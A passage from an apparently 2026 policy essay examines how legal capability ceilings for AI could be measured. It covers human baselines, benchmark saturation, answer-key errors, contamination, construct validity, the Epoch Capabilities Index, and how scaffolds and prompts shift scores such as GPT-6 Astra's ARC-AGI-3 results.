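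Few baselines are described in this much detail. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that current methods aren't rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, lists what developers should disclose, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and left a few out of every report. If a report doesn't give the "experts'" qualifications, an inspector can't tell whether the system outperformed professors or students.

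### Paying for the best

Persuasion is one of the few abilities for which researchers have recruited top performers and paid them to win. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people and AI systems argued for British policy positions in text conversations. Listeners rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

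Randomly chosen online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points. Professional charity canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved it by 6.9 points, and roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2. The strongest group in the first round of tests moved it by 8.3 points. This group was made up of 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

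AI beat every group, leading the online workers by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. If a law required a lead of five points, AI would count as outperforming the professional canvassers at persuasion but not the champion debaters. Job titles are also a poor guide to who persuades best, since the canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had done well in the tournament.

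None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI average. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing "all humans" on a task of this kind, but it is still a sample, and a developer contesting a ban would need to find only one person who could beat the system. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that their persuaders were talking to strangers.

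The conditions of the comparison mattered as much as the people in it. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's. When the researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way.

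Whether AI "outperforms" champion debaters at persuasion therefore depends on whether speed counts as part of the performance. It surely does for a regulator worried about mass manipulation, because nobody who deploys such a system has to slow it down. A regulator who wanted to compare the quality of the arguments might prefer the comparison with the slowed-down AI.

Time had a different effect in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills that the research organization METR published in November 2024. It consists of seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. About 82% of the attempts made measurable progress, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

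With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, a total METR reached by combining several separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but people made better use of extra time. Developers have long since replaced the models METR tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Legislators would still face the same problem with any model whose results improve with time at a different rate from people's, because the official who sets the time limit can determine which side scores higher.

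These studies are also expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues needed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people for four experiments on a single ability. A law that listed 100 abilities would need a human baseline for each, and good baselines for the rarest skills would require people who can earn more doing other work.

### People who use AI

In most of these tests people worked without AI, a restriction that is becoming artificial in many professions. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that this may depend on the task. Their example is a self-driving car, which would replace a person driving a modern car with safety aids, so it makes sense to compare it with that person when judging whether it is safe enough.

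There is a similar case for letting the humans in the comparison use AI when the limit is a capability ceiling. If the fear is that people could not supervise or stop a system, the people trying to do so would be using every tool they had. A team with good software may be able to manage a system that outwits an unaided expert.

The problem with this comparison is that the human standard rises as the technology improves. If people may use the system being tested, they can submit its answers unchanged, so it can't outperform them unless using it makes them worse. That happened to the consultants in the 2023 experiment, but it would be a strange reason to ban a system.

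Suppose the law instead compares each new system with people who can use only AI already on the market, and forbids the system if it beats them by more than five points. The first new system leads by four points, so it is legal. People start using it and catch up. The next system then leads by another four points. If this continues, the tenth system will be 40 points above the original human reference, and no developer will have broken the law. This rule limits how far each release can get ahead of the last one, which may be worth doing, but it doesn't limit the total gain over many releases.

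A legislature could prevent this by comparing AI with human performance at a fixed date. The Forecasting Research Institute does so in its definition of AGI, which compares AI with professionals "based on 2025 performance". That phrase is enough for a survey, but a regulator would need records of what professionals could do in 2025, and would have to collect them before the professionals' abilities changed.

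An agency could store thousands of reports, designs and spreadsheets by human experts, and years later ask judges to compare them with a new system's work without knowing which was which. It couldn't do the same for debates, because a debater's replies depend on what the opponent says. New test questions also need new human answers, and by 2035 there may be few programmers who have ever worked without AI. Testing them without it would show how well they cope without their usual tools, not how well programmers worked in 2025.

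People's unaided abilities may shift as well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that strong board-game programs have made human players better. After coaching, their debaters used 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before, although the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. A reference frozen in 2025 would not reflect such improvement, so a system could break the law by exceeding the professionals of that year while current professionals still outperformed it. The reference would also omit occupations that didn't exist in 2025.

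## Can a benchmark keep measuring a system that has mastered it?

As AI systems improve, more of them answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call this saturation, and it would happen even if a legislature permanently fixed the human reference. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that two bad models can both score 0%, and two good models can both score 100%, even when one is much better than the other. The benchmark can therefore compare only models that score between these extremes.

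The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra include a saturated test and an unsaturated one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, six recent models all score from 92.6% to 96.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the same six score from 19.1% to 57.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second on the science questions and last on the coding test.

### The life of a threshold

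FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. The hardest FrontierMath problems would take a specialist several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems in a single run in autumn 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for a later model, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for a model from Anthropic. OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

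| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The corrected version has 43 problems, two of them public. If only the 41 private ones count toward the score, 97.6% means that Astra solved 40, so a later system could outscore it by only one problem.

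If a legislature had decided in autumn 2025 to forbid any system that scored above 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the limit would have been almost four times GPT-5 Pro's score. Several companies' models would still have exceeded it within a year, leaving little time to pass the bill and for an agency to start work. Experts would not necessarily have given better warning. In spring 2026, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the FrontierMath team expected the benchmark to saturate in the next year or two. The best score on its easier tiers was then 50%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on them the same year.

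The test also changed while the models were improving. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organization corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Part of the jump from 38% to about 75% may therefore come from these changes. A statute that named the original version would have required inspectors to keep using problems that its makers had found faulty.

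A law needs only one threshold, so a test doesn't have to separate the systems far above it, as long as the test still distinguishes systems near it. A threshold of 50% on Tier 4, for example, would cover GPT-6 Astra and any stronger system. But some proposed ceilings apply only to systems that far outperform humans, so their tests must allow scores well above the human score.

### Scoring higher than the answer key

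If human experts average 92% on a test and the law prohibits a lead of more than ten points, no system could break the law, because it would have to score above 102%. A regulator could switch to harder questions on which experts average 50%, which leaves plenty of room for a system to score higher. But the people who wrote the questions had to know the answers, so a perfect score shows only that the system can do what those people could do between them.

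The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that in 2025 the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. That made the comparison unusually fair, but a system that earns all 42 points only ties with any student who does the same, and the score can't show whether the problems were difficult or trivial for it. If a developer announces a perfect score, a regulator can conclude that the system "matches" the best competitors at these problems, but not that it "significantly outperforms" them.

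To measure a system that has mastered a benchmark, researchers need tasks whose results they can check without already knowing the answer. One of the two kinds Epoch AI recommends is the optimization task, in which the system tries to improve a number that has no obvious maximum. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs. If an expert doubles a program's speed and a system makes it ten times as fast, the system's version is five times as fast as the expert's. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also needed no answer key, because they measured how far listeners changed their minds.

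The other kind is the open problem, a question that people have tried and failed to answer. OpenAI gives an example about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped reduce it to 186. Such a claim can be harder to check than an exam answer, since a proof may run to many pages and contain a subtle mistake. A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of this difficulty by accepting a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from earlier ones. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to test AI on 68 unsolved problems.

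A system that solves an open problem has done something nobody had done before. This is weaker evidence that nobody could have done it, because only a few people have tried some of the problems that have stayed open for decades. The choice of problems also depends on taste. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who expects every colleague to look at some choices in a similar collection and wonder "why on earth did they include that?"

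A failure is even harder to interpret, because no human has solved these problems either. A system that fails at all 68 could be far below the best mathematicians, level with them or well ahead of them.

These methods also work only in mathematics, programming and a few other fields where a computer can check the result. A person has to judge a diagnosis, a legal strategy or advice to a grieving friend, and an evaluator who can't follow a brilliant argument may mark it down. Regulators applying a law about "most cognitive tasks" could therefore measure performance above human level well on only a small part of those tasks.

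### Faulty questions and remembered answers

A score in the middle of the range can also be wrong, because benchmarks contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems, each a real request for a change to one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the request and the project's code, and has to write the change. Hidden tests, which are short programs from the original project, check whether the new code works.

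OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second inspection. The company took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). The most common flaw was a hidden test that was too strict. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the request never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for changes the request hadn't asked for.

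The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full set. Tests that are stricter than the task lower scores, so a programmer who did exactly what each request said might score no more than about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

The same audit also found contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which pushes scores up. The 12 projects are public, so their code and corrections are likely to be in the text that developers collect for training. OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original correction or the exact wording of the request for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

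Memory can even help a model pass a faulty test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the request alone. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail from the project's later release notes that the hidden test required. If all 31 successes came from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. Even knowing about both faults, one can't tell whether a score of 80.9% is too high or too low.

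OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents with a human supervisor judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a team of engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI settled on about 30%. Most of the faults again lower scores, but some tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

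By then the best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. Those passes could come from lax tests, lucky guesses about what the hidden tests required, or memorized solutions, although OpenAI found much less contamination in this set than in the older one.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Effect on the score |
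|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct work | both SWE-bench sets | lowers it |
| The task description omits or misstates a requirement | both SWE-bench sets | lowers it |
| Tests accept incomplete work | SWE-Bench Pro | raises it |
| The model saw the answer in training | mainly SWE-bench Verified | raises it |

Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* adds that such flaws can change models' rankings as well as their scores, promoting weak models and penalizing strong ones. Under a ceiling, the developer of a system just above the line would look for flaws that had raised its score, such as lax tests and leaked answers, while the regulator would look for flaws that had lowered it, such as correct solutions marked as failures.

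Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as systems improve. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong entries in the key, and a system whose mistakes never match the key's. If the system answers 60% of all questions correctly, 430 of its answers are marked wrong, and only 30 of those are right. If it answers 98% correctly, 69 are marked wrong, and 49 of those are right. For a very strong system, then, a "wrong" mark more often reflects an error in the key than a mistake by the system. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, corrections to FrontierMath affected 42% of its problems, and the review that led to them used AI to look for errors. People then had to check what the AI had flagged.

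One way to detect memorization is to write new questions of the same type and see whether the score falls. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, a test based on known software flaws, on which Astra had scored 100%. The company was concerned that some of these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

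The drop is too large to ignore, but memorization may not explain all of it. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI did not report how human experts did on either version. A regulator would want the same people to attempt both versions. If they scored about the same on both while the model did much worse on the newer one, contamination would be a much more likely explanation.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

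A benchmark could have perfect questions that no model has seen and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call the match between a test and the ability it is supposed to measure construct validity. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is named after software engineering, but a high score on it is only evidence about making small changes to Python projects. The claim that "AI outperforms software engineers" needs further evidence, because engineers also have to find out what customers want, design new programs and work in other languages.

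*Measuring what matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, examined 445 benchmarks for weaknesses of this sort. Roughly half were meant to test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half came with an argument that they measured what they were supposed to. 38% reused questions from existing benchmarks or exams, which makes contamination more likely. Many also lacked statistical tests, so one model could appear better than another by chance.

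The Oxford Internet Institute gives medical exams as an example in its announcement of the review. These exams test a small part of what a doctor does. Unlike an AI system, a student who passes has usually also spent years on hospital wards.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Greg Burnham writes that some models that do well on advanced science questions make simple mistakes, such as recommending walking to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. He thinks such mistakes are getting rarer and expects them to matter little in practice, because a system working on a larger task would often notice and correct them. Still, a test labelled "reasoning" that contained only science questions would not reveal them.

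Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers precisely define the ability being tested, choose questions that cover all of it and report the uncertainty in the results. An agency could follow this advice for a single skill such as translating contracts, but it could hardly do so for "human cognitive performance", which the bills before Congress leave undefined.

### Many tests on one scale

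Since any single test saturates, Epoch AI combines around 40 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a number for its ability, C, and each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

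When a model's ability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. A computer program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores together. The benchmarks only need to share enough models to form a chain. For example, a medium test connects an easy test to a hard one if one model has taken the easy and medium tests and another has taken the medium and hard ones.

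Saturation follows from the formula. Epoch AI gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A 10-point rise in ability on the index, from 145 to 155, lifts the expected score from 48% to 88%, but the same rise from 166 to 176 lifts it only from 98.7% to 99.8%. The index can still measure the second rise if the models score somewhere in the middle on a harder benchmark.

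This makes AI progress easier to follow over many years, because the index has no maximum and can include models that took different tests. But it still needs new tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a system that scored above 90% on everything could not be placed on the index until someone wrote harder tests.

Difficulty values are also least reliable for new, hard tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, says its difficulty estimates for the hardest tests are probably too high, because few models have done well on those tests yet. The index is therefore least certain near the top, where a ceiling is most likely to be.

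Epoch AI set the scale by two models rather than by human performance, giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute scores "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing models with one another. It adds that a model's score may shift when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested the model, and that Epoch AI may revise the two fixed scores.

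Epoch AI intends ten points to represent the same improvement anywhere on its index, but whether they do depends on the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different formula could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them, which would matter in a law that forbade systems "20 points above" some reference.

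A panel of people could take the same benchmarks and be placed on the index. But the method assumes that each test-taker has a single ability, and people and machines find different things hard. For example, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of some IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. The staff's informal trials suggest that a person can do the exercise in well under half an hour.

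Suppose a person scores 25% on a mathematics test and 90% on a visual test like this one, and that both tests have the difficulty and slope of ARC-AGI. The first score implies an ability of about 140 and the second about 156, so the average "human level" would be 148. A system at 150 would exceed that level even though it might be very bad at assembling a wardrobe.

Models also differ from one another in this way, though less dramatically. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra leads the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, Astra scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

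Instead of comparing AI with humans, a legislature could forbid any system that scores more than, say, 20 points above GPT-5. That rule would be clear as long as the statute also fixed the benchmarks and the method of calculating the score. It would limit how far AI may advance beyond an existing machine, but it would not establish whether that machine, or one 20 points above it, outperforms people.

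### Secret questions, replaced often

The usual remedy for contamination is to write the questions privately and replace them before they leak. Based on its experience with SWE-bench, OpenAI recommends privately written benchmarks, which it says take more resources but are increasingly necessary.

FrontierMath offers a partial test of whether keeping problems secret works. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems the company had access to and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what training on the answers would be expected to produce. On Tiers 1–3 it did better on the problems for which OpenAI had solutions, 52% against 42%. Epoch AI did not consider either difference statistically significant, so the comparison gives no good evidence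 of a leak. Even so, a legislature would be unlikely to let a company fund the benchmark that determines whether its own product is legal and see more than half of the problems beforehand.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because only a few people can check a private question. FrontierMath's mistakes stayed in the test while the best models' scores on Tier 4 rose from 13% to 38%. An agency could let independent experts review the questions if they are bound to keep them confidential. It would also need to run the tests on computers that the developer doesn't control, since a developer that hosts the system can record the questions, which would then no longer be secret.

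Replacing the questions creates another difficulty, because the new set has to be exactly as hard as the old one. For example, a law might forbid systems that score 75% or more on a test with the slope of ARC-AGI. A system that scored 80% would be illegal. If the next year's questions were three ECI points harder, the same system would score 68% and become legal without having changed.

Exam boards deal with this by repeating some old questions in each new paper and adjusting the marks. A regulator could do the same, but the repeated questions are the ones most likely to have leaked. If a system remembers those questions, they look easier than they are and the new ones look harder than they are, so the adjustment gives the system too much credit on the new questions.

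Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems, and that AI can speed up the writing of new tests. A steady supply of new tests may well be enough for researchers who only want to know which model is ahead. But each new benchmark is more expensive to create and mark, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong. A regulator who replaced questions every year would need experts who can both write problems that the latest systems can't solve and recognize correct answers. Those experts will be hardest to find in the subjects where AI is furthest ahead.

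## How much of a score belongs to the prompt and the surrounding software?

Even on a test with new, error-free questions, the same AI model can score 63% or almost 100%, depending on the software around it. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. A language model by itself only turns one piece of text into another and keeps nothing between requests, so it needs the scaffold to carry out a long piece of work.

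Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to find out why a sales program reports the wrong total. The scaffold puts together the prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt contains general instructions, the shopkeeper's request and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs programs. The model responds with a request to open a file. The scaffold opens it, adds the contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which responds with its next request. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.

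A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to cut or summarize a conversation that grows too long. Many scaffolds also let the model save notes in a file and reopen them later. If the corrected program crashes, the scaffold passes the error message to the model and lets it try again. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model at once, so that one plans the work, others do parts of it and another checks the results.

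*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment that measured some of these parts separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the agent's score, tools added 3.3, and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) added 2.2. Changing the standing instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3 points. The gains seem to level off quickly, at least in programming, where a minimal scaffold reportedly reaches about 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

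### What counts as the system?

In a law that forbids "AI systems" above some level, the term could mean three things. The narrowest is the weights, the numbers that training produces. But weights can't take a test like ARC-AGI-3 by themselves, because some program has to describe each screen to the model and pass on its moves.

On a broader reading, the limit applies to the product, meaning the weights plus the scaffold the developer sells with them. An inspector can buy the product and test it. But the developer could get under the limit by removing a memory feature, and anyone with access to the same weights could put it back.

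The broadest reading covers the weights combined with any software someone may write. The "easily be modified" wording in S. 2938 and the first Sanders–Casar summary suggests this reading, because writing a scaffold is far easier than training a model. Taken literally, this reading is too broad, because someone could write a scaffold that sends every chess position to a chess program, and any model able to copy out a move would then beat every human player. An inspector would need a rule about how much of the work the software may do.

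That rule is harder to write when the model writes the software itself. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and one to model the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. But a regulator who wants to know what Astra can do has little reason to ignore tools that Astra can make whenever it needs them.

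### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two main results for it on the same private set of ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what the model carries over from one move to the next. Like other recent models, Astra writes out private reasoning before it answers. With the Standard harness, it carries over only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, this harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a method called compaction.

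ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. When the setting is held fixed, changing the harness changes the score by 36 to 80 points, so no single number of points can be attributed to it. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run instead of an average, so differences of a point or two mean little. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the Provider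 Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

ARC Prize calls the Standard harness an "apples-to-apples" comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a company designed for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily readers can confuse the two. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

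According to The Decoder, the foundation also chose a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built software for a particular task. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

That objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, whose features are not strategies for any particular game. OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, began deleting the oldest messages too. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction,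 as it does in its own products. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

A ceiling depends on comparing machines with people, and a harness that is fair between companies can still make that comparison unfair. Human players don't lose their train of thought after each move, so in that respect the Provider Adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with human testers, even though the Standard harness is better for ranking models.

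### Prompts and marking

Small changes to a prompt once had large effects on scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested 53 tasks, changing only the layout, such as capital letters, colons, spacing and the numbering of options. The median difference between the best and worst of ten random layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest difference, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA models led by at least two points, a different layout gave the other a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

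Newer models seem much less sensitive to the prompt on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports tests of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers compared giving no special instructions, telling the models to act as an expert, and requiring a strict answer format. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 97% and 99% each time. Scores that high leave little room for a better prompt to help, but a worse prompt could still have lowered them, and none of these did.

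*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a yes-or-no legal task on which GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when given the benchmark's own prompt, which includes solved examples. About half of the correct answers were "yes", so the model's accuracy was close to chance. With a simpler prompt without the examples, it got 143 of 154 questions right (92.9%). An inspector who followed the benchmark's instructions would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't do the task.

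Marking software can also hide a model's ability. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small open models to reason step by step before choosing among answers A to D. The marking program read only the first character of each reply. Since many replies began with words such as "Looking" or "First", it marked them wrong, and average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. When the researchers extracted the final choice from the same replies, accuracy returned to between 76% and 81%.

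### Same model, different evaluators

Most published scores come from evaluators who each use their own scaffold, so it is hard to know why two scores for a model differ. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five current models with three scaffolds on the same questions. GAIA consists of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold alternates between thinking and acting, the second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a complete plan before acting.

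Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference between scaffolds, 28 percentage points on the harder questions. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference falls to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two better scaffolds. The difference for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. However, the simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, so some of the difference may come from the tool.

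Sometimes the choice of scaffold hardly matters. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve other models by training them further, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% with Anthropic's scaffold and 17.3% with an open-source one. In every other case, the model did better with its maker's scaffold than with the open-source one.

The most extreme claim comes from Strands Agents, a maker of open-source agent software, which says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's harness and 30.16% with the official one. This is the vendor's own result, and its announcement doesn't make clear which games it used. A run on ARC Prize's private games would be much better evidence, particularly given how badly Opus 4.6 did on an unfamiliar game with a hand-made harness.

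Such differences matter less for ranking models than for setting a fixed limit, which depends on the scores themselves. In a 2026 study cited by Starace, Ndzomga tested 33 scaffolds and found that the models' scores changed but their order stayed fairly stable.

### How much training is a scaffold worth?

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean more or less than ten on a test of general knowledge. To compare improvements across tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses a later enhancement as the extra training that would have given the same improvement:

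compute-equivalent gain = (training compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one) ÷ (training compute the enhanced model had)

Training compute is the number of computing operations used to train a model. If an enhanced model does as well as a plain one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

In one example, a model generated 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to recognize correct solutions, picked the best. With this method, a small model scored higher than a larger one trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the method was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the second model took about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, but each answer took 200 times as much compute to produce.

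| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Prompt includes a few solved examples | over 26 on one language test, less on others | none | 5–50 times |
| Model learns to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
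| Agent tries and compares many possible steps | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. They relied on other researchers' results and warn that individual estimates are rough. A gain can also be high because further training did little to improve the plain model on that test. In one case their method produced a gain of 1,200,000, a sign that the extrapolation had failed. They also suspect that gains shrink when developers combine enhancements, so gains of 5 and 10 would probably combine to less than 50.

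The measure works badly for agent scaffolds. A model without tools can't open a web page, so no amount of training compute would match the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead.

Even so, their figures show a gap in rules that count training operations, such as the Sanders–Casar pause at 10^25. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would fall below that threshold. But an enhancement equivalent to five times as much training would make it do as well on the relevant test as a model trained with 2 × 10^25, and might add less than 1% to the count.

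Developers have since built some of these enhancements into their models. For example, OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so users no longer need to ask for step-by-step reasoning. A newer estimate of the shortfall uses Epoch AI's capability index instead of training compute. Starace reports that Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of testing. That is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index.

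### When a lawful model becomes unlawful

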